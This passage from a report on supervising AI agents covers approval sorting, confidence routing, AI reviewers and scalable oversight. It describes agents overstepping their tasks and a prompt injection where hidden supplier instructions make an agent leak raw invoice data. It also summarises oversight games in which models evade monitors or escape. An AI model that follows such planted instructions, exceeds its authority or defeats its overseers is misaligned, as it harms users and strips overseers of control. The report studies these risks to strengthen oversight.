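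A single batch of changes is also easier to judge than a long series of commands, whose text may not reveal their effects. A command to build a program looks routine even if a malicious component will use it to read the user's passwords. Undo cannot reverse the theft of a password, so the file system requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files. Users also need to have the undo function in place before the agent starts work. Among reported cases with a known outcome, 40% involved losses that nobody could fully recover. People probably report bad losses more often than trivial ones, so the true share may be lower.

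### Ten actions of an office agent

Suppose each claims handler has an agent that takes 150 actions a day and at first asks for approval before each one. The office then sorts the actions as follows.

| Action | Times a day | Treatment | Requests after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the handler's claim files | 60 | Allow, read-only | 0 |
| Draft a reply | 20 | Allow | 0 |
| Move an internal meeting | 5 | Allow | 0 |
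| Add a note to a claim | 25 | Later check | 0 |
| Delete a duplicate document | 6 | Later check, with 30 days to restore it | 0 |
| Send a claimant a routine update | 18 | 15-minute delay | 0 |
| Pay an approved claim up to €200 | 8 | Allow within the daily limit | 0 |
| Pay an approved claim over €200 | 4 | Prior approval | 4 |
| Send a claim file to an outside expert | 3 | Prior approval | 3 |
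| Give another agent access to claims | 1 | Forbid | 0 |

Sorting cuts the number of requests by 95%, from 150 to seven, but cuts the handler's time by only about a third. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an ordinary request took a median of 16 seconds. At that speed, 150 requests take 40 minutes and cost €30 at the office's rate. After sorting, the handler spends 14 minutes on seven careful approvals, three minutes scanning the delayed messages, and ten minutes checking ten of the 31 notes and deletions, for a total of 27 minutes, or about €20. The main benefit is that the handler can now give two minutes to each payment or disclosure that could do real harm.

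Yan found a similarly small saving in time. People without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to approve every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9. But total time, including the time to set the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

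The group with rules also blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with about 60% in the group that had to decide on every action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions. People approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and were carried out. Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as going beyond the task, yet 88% of the people who had to decide on every action allowed it. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Even so, the office would do better to settle most categories itself than to let each handler choose "ask" for everything.

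### Steering, monitoring and auditing

Approvals are only one way to supervise an agent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) is an observational study of a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. It describes three kinds of supervision: steering the agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing its work afterwards.

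Steering includes setting permissions and explaining the task. The laboratory team debated how much detail to put in the prompt. With a short prompt, the agent had to work out more of the method itself and could misread the goal. Writing a long prompt could take so much effort that delegating the task was no longer worthwhile, and in a test the prompt could give away the solution. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt but cost more to run with the long one.

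The lead researcher used a simple graph to monitor the agent as it identified when a fruit fly's legs were on the ground. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the two lines on the graph did not alternate, something had gone wrong. But if the agent moved data between two programming languages that number items differently, every label could shift by one video frame and the graph could still look plausible. Monitoring a live agent is harder because the person has to interpret such signs before the agent moves on.

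The team found one mistake only by auditing how an agent had worked. The agent was supposed to average the speed of each fly and then average the results across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all, and by chance the answer was close enough to pass. Such an audit can be expensive. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute and cost the claims office about €23.

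Passi and Singh conclude that the power to intervene is not enough, since a stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Their cases come from specialists testing agents in one laboratory, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often. The claims office could still apply the point to later checks by having each claim note show which document each fact came from, so that the note takes much less time to check.

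### When harmless steps add up

Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. The office's agent could pay the same claimant €180 five times in one day without breaking either spending limit. A limit per claimant would stop that, but other combinations are harder to anticipate.

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, but the report would disclose the raw data, which the user has forbidden.

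One response is to have people approve the agent's plan before it starts work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Anthropic's figures do not show how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Approving a plan would not have prevented the invoice disclosure, because the agent departed from its task only after starting.

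The alternative is to show the person the combined effect just before an action that is hard to undo. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
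| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts around the combined effect may have helped further, but the experiment was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, people did 7.9 percentage points better with this arrangement than with the full log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Real reviewers might do worse than the volunteers, because unsafe requests would be much rarer.

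Software can enforce some restrictions on combined effects without asking a person for approval. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records which data went into each file and blocks actions that would break the user's instructions or that it cannot assess. In 120 simulated attacks on each of two agents, it cut runs with a forbidden effect from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the monitor, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When the monitor's records were incomplete, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks succeeded.

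The claims office needs a similar restriction on routine updates. Its agent is allowed to read medical reports and draft messages, so it could put one claimant's diagnosis in an email to another. The office could require prior approval for any update that contains information from outside the recipient's own claim, with the source of the information shown beside the message. Other updates could go out after the usual delay.

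## Choosing which cases go to a reviewer

Sorting actions by their consequences works when some are plainly more dangerous than others. But the claims office's AI system makes the same kind of decision 10,000 times a day, and these decisions differ in how likely they are to be wrong. Reviewing everything lost the office money, so it needs a way to send reviewers only the decisions most likely to be wrong.

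Choosing which cases to review depends on a routing signal, a score available for each case before anyone knows whether the output is right. The simplest is the confidence the AI system states in its own answer. Another is how often the system gives the same answer across several runs on the same case, though the extra runs cost money.

### Setting a threshold and testing it

Threshold routing sends a case to a person when its score falls below a fixed value. An organisation can set it up in five steps:

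1. Take a random sample of past cases and have people establish the right answer to each.
2. Record the routing signal for each case and rank the cases from least to most confident.
3. Split the sample at random. Use one part to measure the error rate at each level of confidence and choose a threshold.
4. Freeze the threshold and apply it to the other part, whose results nobody has yet looked at.
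5. Use the threshold on live cases only if it also meets the target there.

The sample has to be random because the errors an organisation already knows about are a biased selection. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that in fraud detection, a purchase may be found to be fraudulent only if nobody declined it. A claims office that learned of errors only through appeals would hear about wrong refusals but hardly ever about wrong payments. The separate test is needed because someone who tries 50 thresholds on the same 400 cases will probably find one that looks good partly by chance.

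Suppose the claims office follows these steps and finds that the least confident 20% of decisions contain 70% of the errors. The table applies the error rates from the office's sample to a full day.

| Decisions, from least to most confident | Wrong decisions | Chance of error | Daily result of reviewing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 150 | 30% | +€15,225 |
| Next 500 | 70 | 14% | +€5,505 |
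| Next 1,000 | 60 | 6% | +€1,290 |
| Next 1,000 | 40 | 4% | −€1,140 |
| Last 7,000 | 80 | 1.1% | −€32,280 |

A review breaks even when the chance of error is about 4.9%, so the office sets the threshold after the first 2,000 decisions. The next table compares this policy with the two extremes.

| Per day | No review | Least confident 20% reviewed | Every decision reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 224 | 320 |
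| Errors introduced by reviewers | 0 | 17 | 96 |
| Share of final decisions that are wrong | 4% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Cost of review | €0 | €9,000 | €45,000 |
| Cost of review plus loss from wrong decisions | €60,000 | €37,980 | €71,400 |

Routing gains the office €22,020 a day compared with no review. Each error caught costs about €40, compared with €141 under full review. Reviewing the other 8,000 decisions as well would cost €36,000 more and leave only 17 fewer errors, because reviewers would correct 96 and introduce 79. On the 7,000 decisions with the highest confidence, they would correct 64 errors and introduce 69, so even an office that cared only about accuracy should not review those.

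### Chow's rule and calibration

Chatrath and colleagues credit Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that recognise printed characters, with the best rule for when to decline to decide. In Chow's setting, a machine can give its best answer or decline, and declining costs less than a mistake. The machine should decline when the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of a mistake. If a review costs €4.50 and an error costs €150, that threshold is 3%. The claims office needs a higher threshold of 4.9% because its reviewers miss some errors and introduce others.

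To apply the rule directly, the office needs a calibrated system, where, for example, about 95% of the decisions given 95% confidence are right. The office could then send reviewers every decision with confidence below about 95.1%.

Threshold routing can work even when confidence scores are not calibrated. A system that is always too confident can still rank its decisions usefully, as long as the less confident ones are wrong more often. The office then estimates the error rate at each confidence level from its sample instead of taking it from the score.

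### When reviewers differ or are in short supply

A confidence threshold does not reflect whether a reviewer would do better than the system. If a receipt is too blurred for either the system or a person to read, a review wastes €4.50. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train a rule to choose between the AI system's answer and a human expert's. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for this approach. Developers usually train the rule on past cases for which they have both the right answer and the expert's decision.

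If one fraud analyst is better than the rest of the team at everything, a rule that assigns each case to the most accurate decision-maker will send that analyst every case, which may be more than one person can handle. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* argues that the best analyst should ideally get only the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to make mistakes.

Suppose an office has 1,000 complex and 1,000 simple claims to review, with 100 errors in each group. It has two reviewers, who can each take 1,000 claims. The stronger one catches 90% of errors in both groups. The weaker one catches 85% in simple claims and 50% in complex ones. If the stronger reviewer takes the complex claims, together they catch 175 errors, compared with 140 if they swap.

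Later methods account for limits on reviewers' time. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides cases into batches, such as a day's work, and limits how many cases each reviewer gets per batch. A monthly limit would not be enough, since an analyst who is free next week cannot help with today's cases. If illness meant the claims office could review only 1,000 decisions one day, it should review the 1,000 with the lowest confidence. It would lose only the €1,290 it usually gains from reviewing the next 1,000.

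*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) models content moderation, where posts wait in a queue and the number of reviewers changes through the day. Sending one more post to a reviewer delays few others when the queue is short and many when it is long, so a fixed threshold can send too few posts in the first case and too many in the second.

Routing also determines what the organisation learns, because reviewers supply right answers only for the cases they see. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* deals with a system that must improve its routing rule from this selective feedback, which also arrives late. Most earlier methods train the rule once on a fixed set of past cases, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). For an organisation starting out, a simple threshold with a daily cap on reviews is easier to test and explain. More elaborate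 methods are worth considering once it has enough records to show that its reviewers differ.

### READY: testing a routing policy before deployment

READY, the framework that Chatrath and colleagues used to compare GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, turns threshold routing into a formal test. It uses these quantities:

- c, the coverage, meaning the share of cases accepted without review;
- a, the share of accepted cases that are right;
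- a_h, the share of reviewed cases that are right after the review;
- R, the reliability, meaning the share of all cases that end up right.

Reliability is the average of the accepted and reviewed cases, weighted by how many there are of each:

R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

With routing, the claims office accepts 80% of decisions without review, and 98.5% of those are right. Of the other 20%, 96.3% are right after review. The office's overall reliability is therefore 0.8 × 98.5% + 0.2 × 96.3%, or about 98.1%.

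The average cost of a case is

C = k_m + k_h(1 − c)

where k_m is the cost of running the agent and k_h the cost of a review. The organisation pays k_m on every case because the agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to review it. If both costs are constant, the cheapest policy is the one that accepts the most cases while still meeting the reliability target.

A risk–coverage curve shows how much a routing signal helps. It plots the error rate among accepted cases against the share of cases accepted. In the claims office, the error rate is 4% when the office accepts every case, 2% when it accepts the most confident 90% and 1.5% when it accepts the most confident 80%. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the curve would be flat at 4%.

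In the clinical-audit test, each of the 16 agent systems could answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". Chatrath and colleagues used each system's stated confidence to decide which cases went to a reviewer. They chose each system's confidence threshold on 375 of the 750 cases and tested it on the other 375. When choosing thresholds, they aimed five percentage points above the reliability target, because a threshold could look good by luck. Over a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with this margin passed the test, compared with 46% without it.

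A policy passed only if its lower confidence bound, an estimate of how low its true reliability could plausibly be, cleared the target. With a target of 76%, Sonnet 5's threshold accepted 264 of the 375 test cases, and about 83.7% of those were right. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 79.5%. Combining that with an assumed accuracy of 90% on the reviewed cases gives 0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90%, or 82.6%, so Sonnet 5 passed. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to reviewers and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%.

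At this target, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%, even though their accuracy was almost equal. GPT-5.4 needed more because its confidence was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was about 68% for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, where 50% is no better than chance. Across the 16 systems, AUROC had almost no relationship with accuracy, so a buyer has to test it separately. At a target of 80%, the gap widened, with review rates of 59.2% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5.

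### How far to trust the READY results

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would be right and did not measure clinicians' accuracy. Under this assumption, no review policy could bring reliability above 90%, because reliability is an average of a and a_h, and a stayed below 90% for every system at every threshold they observed. A hospital that needed 95% would have to find better reviewers or a better agent.

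The assumption also affects how much review each system needs. If only 80% of reviewed cases were right, Sonnet 5's review rate for the 76% target would rise from 29.6% to 41.6%, and GPT-5.4's from 39.2% to 68.8%. READY reports the lowest review accuracy at which each original policy would still pass, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could compare these figures with its own clinicians' results before choosing a system.

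The review rate also depends on what counts as a right answer. In about 22% of runs, the agent made a serious mistake investigating the case, sometimes while reaching the correct verdict. When the researchers counted these runs as failures, the average review rate across systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

All the researchers are affiliated with Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services for AI systems and could benefit if businesses decide they need this kind of testing. Many of them also created the clinical case set. They published results that went against their expectations, but independent researchers should still repeat the comparison on other work.

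Even taken at face value, the results make the claims office's figure of 70% of errors found in 20% of decisions look optimistic. The half of cases in which Sonnet 5 was least confident contained about 70% of its errors, and the equivalent half for GPT-5.4 contained about 62%. To match the office's figure, its system would need an AUROC of at least about 76%, but the best of the 16 systems reached 71%. Claims may be easier to rank than clinical audits, but the office shouldn't assume so.

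| Share of errors in the least confident 20% | Errors corrected per day | Final error rate | Daily result compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no better than random) | 64 | 3.6% | −€2,280 |
| 40% | 128 | 2.9% | +€7,440 |
| 70% | 224 | 1.9% | +€22,020 |

Routing starts to save money when the reviewed fifth of cases contains about a quarter of the errors, so even a mediocre signal can be good enough. But routing with such a signal would leave the office with far more wrong decisions than full review, which an office with a strict limit on errors might not be able to accept.

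### The MASAI breast screening trial

Breast screening in Sweden offers strong field evidence on using an AI risk score to divide human work. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to either this double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Two radiologists also read any examination the software failed to score.

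The AI system also helped the radiologists find cancers. They could see the risk score while they worked, and for scores of 8 and above the system marked suspicious areas on the image. They were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading.

The trial's main question took longer to answer because it concerned interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the answer in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines both sets of results.

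| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

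Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* highlights a 12% fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had planned to test whether they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they only just could. So the claim that the large cut in readings did not make screening much worse is safer than the claim that it prevented interval cancers.

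The trial introduced routing and gave radiologists marks and risk scores at the same time, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from routing. Taking a second reader away from most examinations would not by itself find more cancers. The extra detections probably came from the marks and risk scores, while routing provided most of the saving in time. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists less inclined to recall women at low risk and more inclined to recall those at high risk. The radiologists still used their own judgment. Their instructions were to recall women in roughly the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

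Every woman in the MASAI trial had at least one radiologist read her images, so the trial supports going from two readers to one in low-risk cases. It is much weaker evidence for going from one reader to none, as the claims office does with 8,000 decisions a day. AJMC, a medical publication, quotes Gommers as saying the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload and free them for other clinical tasks.

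Other organisations can generalise only so far from this trial, because it used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, most of them highly experienced, in a country with a low recall rate. Hernström and colleagues had not yet worked out whether the radiologists' time saved was worth more than the price of the AI system. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method.

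### Errors made with high confidence

A confidence threshold cannot catch errors made with high confidence. In the half of cases where Sonnet 5 was most confident, about 16% of its verdicts were wrong. Across all 16 systems in the READY test, "no" verdicts had an average confidence of 89% but were right only 66% of the time. "Medically ambiguous" verdicts had an average confidence of 80% but were right only 34% of the time.

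Reviewers may never see such errors, and they may fall mainly on one group. The interview-scoring system could misread the speech of applicants whose first language is not English and still report high confidence, because it has no sign that the transcript is wrong. A threshold would then send the employer's reviewers the wrong applicants. In MASAI, AI-supported screening found more cancers overall but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 versus 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. That difference may be due to chance, and an earlier study did not suggest that AI gives these cancers low scores, but the difference shows why an organisation should check results for each type of case.

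One remedy is to add rules that ignore confidence. Chatrath and colleagues tried sending every "indeterminate" verdict to a reviewer and using the threshold only for the rest. This needed slightly less review on average (48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were right only about half the time, so the type of verdict was useful for choosing which cases to review. An organisation also needs to audit a sample of the cases that nobody reviewed, since it has no other reliable way to count the confident errors it missed.

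### Changes in the mix of cases

A threshold may not work for cases unlike those used to set it. Suppose a storm brings the claims office 1,000 claims a day of a kind its AI system has rarely seen. The system decides them with high confidence and gets 10% of them wrong. If these claims replace 1,000 of the office's safest decisions, about 89 more errors a day would take effect without review. Those errors would cost about €13,300 a day, or 60% of the daily gain from routing. The number of cases sent to reviewers would hardly change, so managers watching the queue would see nothing unusual.

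If the system were instead less confident about the storm claims, the same threshold could send reviewers 3,000 cases on a day when they had time for 2,000. A daily cap would prevent this overload but leave some risky cases unchecked.

The results of a READY test apply only to the agent, tools and kinds of case tested. If any of these changes materially, the organisation has to run the agent again on new cases. If only the reliability target or the cost of review changes, it can recalculate the threshold from its existing records. An organisation could also change its policy automatically when conditions shift. Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, estimate the uncertainty that comes from the system's lack of relevant knowledge, and use that estimate to switch between rules for deferring to people. In fraud detection, their two methods did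 better than existing ones.

### Coarse confidence scores

Some systems use so few confidence values that an organisation has little choice of threshold. In the READY test, Gemini-3.1-Pro used five, while GPT-5.4-mini used 36. Gemini-3.1-Pro's strictest threshold short of full review sent 33.6% of cases to a person. That threshold missed the required margin on the cases used for choosing thresholds, so the procedure sent every case to review. On the test cases, the same threshold would have met the 76% target.

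Coarse scores can also make a better signal look worse. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the cases used for choosing thresholds, and Qwen ranked its answers better. But Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for only 33.9%, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen achieved 87.4% reliability, far above the target. An organisation can avoid overshooting the target in this way by reviewing a random share of the cases with the same score, or by ranking those cases on something else, such as the size of the claim.

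### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Good routing removes easy cases from reviewers' work. In the claims office, 98.2% of reviewed decisions are right if reviewers see every case, but only 96.3% are right if they see just the least confident fifth. Reviewers are equally good at finding errors in both calculations, and the figure falls only because the least confident cases contain more errors to begin with. READY's constant 90% does not account for this effect, although Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that review may succeed less often on a harder selection of cases.

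Reviewers may also perform worse. A claim that is hard for the AI system may have missing documents or contradictory statements that make it hard for a person too, and it may take longer to check.

| On the 2,000 routed decisions | Daily gain compared with no review |
|---|---|
| Six minutes each, 80% of errors corrected | €22,020 |
| Ten minutes each, 80% corrected | €16,020 |
| Six minutes each, 60% corrected | €13,620 |
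| Ten minutes each, 60% corrected | €7,620 |

Routing still helps in every row, but in the last one about two-thirds of the expected gain is lost. The ten-minute reviews also take 333 hours a day instead of 200, and a constant run of difficult cases can strain reviewers. Before the office sets its budget, it should time its reviewers and measure their detection rate on the cases the threshold selects, since results from an ordinary mix of claims would probably be too favourable.

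## Using AI reviewers to save human time

After routing, people at the claims office still have 2,000 decisions a day to check, which takes 200 hours. An AI reviewer is a model or classifier that checks another AI system's work before or instead of a person. It could do part of this checking at a far lower cost per case than a person, but it also makes mistakes, and they may be the same ones that the system it checks makes.

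### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | What the AI reviewer does | What the person still sees |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Passes the cases it judges to be right | Only the cases it did not pass |
| Flagging | Picks out suspect cases that nobody would otherwise check | The flagged cases, on top of the usual reviews |
| Explaining | Points to a possible problem and gives reasons | Every case, with the AI reviewer's comments |
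| Deciding alone | Approves or blocks actions within fixed limits | Only what falls outside the limits, such as repeated blocks |

An AI reviewer saves the most human time when it clears cases or decides them alone, but any error it passes takes effect unless a later audit finds it. Flagging adds work for people but can catch errors that routing misses. Explaining saves only minutes per case, because a person still reads everything.

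### What clearing and flagging are worth to the claims office

Suppose an AI reviewer checks all 2,000 routed decisions at 20 cents each, or €400 a day, and clears half of them. People then do 1,000 fewer reviews, which saves €4,500. The routed decisions contain 280 errors. If the AI reviewer wrongly clears 10% of them, 28 errors skip human review. People would have corrected about 22 of those, so the office loses €3,360. The office also avoids about ten false overrides on the cleared decisions, which saves €1,460. The net gain is about €2,200 a day.

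| Share of errors wrongly cleared | Errors that skip human review | Daily gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | +€3,900 |
| 10% | 28 | +€2,200 |
| About 16% | 46 | €0 |
| 20% | 56 | −€1,200 |
| 50% (no better than random) | 140 | −€11,400 |

The price of the AI reviewer matters much less than its mistakes. Doubling the price would cost the office €400 a day, about as much as wrongly clearing three more errors.

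The office could also have the AI reviewer flag suspect cases among the 8,000 decisions that no person checks. These include 120 errors, all made with fairly high confidence. Having the AI reviewer check all 8,000 decisions costs €1,600 a day. If it finds half the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct decisions, people have about 218 extra cases to review and the office gains €4,400 a day. If it wrongly flags 10% of the correct decisions, the gain shrinks to €600. At the 2% rate, the AI reviewer has to find at least 18% of the errors to pay for itself, and it may not do so if it tends to make the same confident mistakes as the AI that made the decisions.

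### Scalable oversight as a saving of human time

Scalable oversight is a family of techniques meant to let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise more capable ones. Given enough time, a person could judge most of what an organisation has to check today, although researchers often justify these techniques with hypothetical actions too subtle for any person to judge. A programmer who read an agent's whole record, its tests and the surrounding code would eventually work out whether a change was harmful, but the organisation doesn't have enough staff time to check every change this way.

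By this argument, a scalable oversight technique succeeds if it achieves the same quality with less human time per action, or better quality with the same time. The argument doesn't cover actions that nobody could judge however much time they spent. It also leaves out delay. An agent may still have to wait even when oversight takes little human time.

The claims office's AI reviewer passes this test. When it wrongly clears 10% of errors, the office spends 100 hours a day on human review and ends up with about 206 wrong decisions. Without the AI reviewer, the office could also cut review to 100 hours by sending people only the 1,000 least confident decisions, but then 232 decisions would be wrong. Getting down to 206 that way would take about 167 hours, so the AI reviewer saves about 67 hours a day at equal accuracy.

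The harder case is a weaker AI system that supervises a stronger one working against it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model this as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. They rate both players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard has a rating of G in the game and the Houdini has H, then

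chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini has a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. Each model also has a general Elo score, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model reaches a minimum general ability, then rises linearly with that ability and levels off. The slope of the rise shows how much extra general ability helps a Guard or a Houdini in that game.

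They fitted these lines to matches between models in four games and estimated how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini's general score was 400 points above the first Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
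| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks best only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of three stages has an 80% chance of success, the whole process succeeds only 51% of the time. Extra stages help most in games where Guards gain more from general ability than Houdinis do. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gain more, and a single stage works best with very capable models.

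These games are simple, and the models were hostile because they were instructed to be. A claims system that makes unintentional mistakes isn't working against its reviewer, so the estimates don't imply that an AI reviewer would miss 90% of its errors. They should concern an organisation that plans to save money by checking a powerful agent with a much weaker model and relies on that check to stop deliberate harm.

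### AI code review

Programmers already use AI reviewers that comment on a proposed change before a person approves it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a service in which several agents look for bugs, check the findings and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. The service finds problems in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. It always leaves approval to a person.

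If a programmer costs $100 an hour, a $20 review pays for itself when it saves 12 minutes of work or catches a bug that would have cost at least $20. The total cost also depends on how often reviews run. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes settings for one review per change, a new review after every update, or reviews only on request. With a review after every update, a change that its author updates five times could cost around $100 to review instead of $20.

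The service seems to increase oversight rather than reduce human work. Before Anthropic introduced it, 16% of the company's changes received substantive comments, and now 54% do. Someone has to read those comments, so false alarms waste time. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but engineers may ignore useless comments without marking them.

Results from a rival tool, CodeRabbit, are much less favourable. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that programmers had replied to, using data up to September 2025. Programmers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, often because the comment was wrong, redundant or outside the scope of the change. Only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments received a reply, and programmers may be more likely to answer the ones they disagree with, so the rejection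 rate for all comments could be lower. Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict rejections, with an F1 score of up to 0.76. A team could use such a model to hide weak comments before anyone reads them.

Programmers also act on AI comments less often than on human ones. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool.

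Evidence on whether AI reviewers save time is mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. But even correct AI output can waste time if it is shown to the wrong person. At Meta, reviews took longer when reviewers could see fixes written by AI, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025). Meta solved the problem by collapsing the fixes on the reviewer's screen and leaving them to the code's author.

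### Classifiers that approve agent actions

Claude Code's auto mode approves or blocks actions without asking a person. Fixed rules first allow edits inside the project folder and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. A classifier checks the rest in two stages. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then reviews what the filter blocked. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands control back to a person.

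Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At these rates, if an organisation's agents took 30,000 harmless steps a day, the fast filter alone would block about 2,550 of them, and the two stages together would block about 120. Adding the second stage reduces interruptions but raises the miss rate. With only 52 test actions, the true miss rate for both stages together could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A false block does little harm here because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so Anthropic could perhaps have accepted more of them.

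In the later experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, whereas the testers had caught 13.6% of them. Anthropic found no decline in longer sessions. Willison accepts on his blog that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but he points out that the remaining 11% would still have gone through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

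An outside test produced much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, in a test of 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier because fixed rules had already allowed them, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that did reach it. This was a stress test built from artificial scenarios, and BestHub is a secondary source, so the result doesn't refute the 17%. Still, a classifier's error rate on one set of actions may be a poor guide to its error rate on another, so an organisation needs to measure that rate on its own agents' work before relying on the classifier.

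### Shared blind spots

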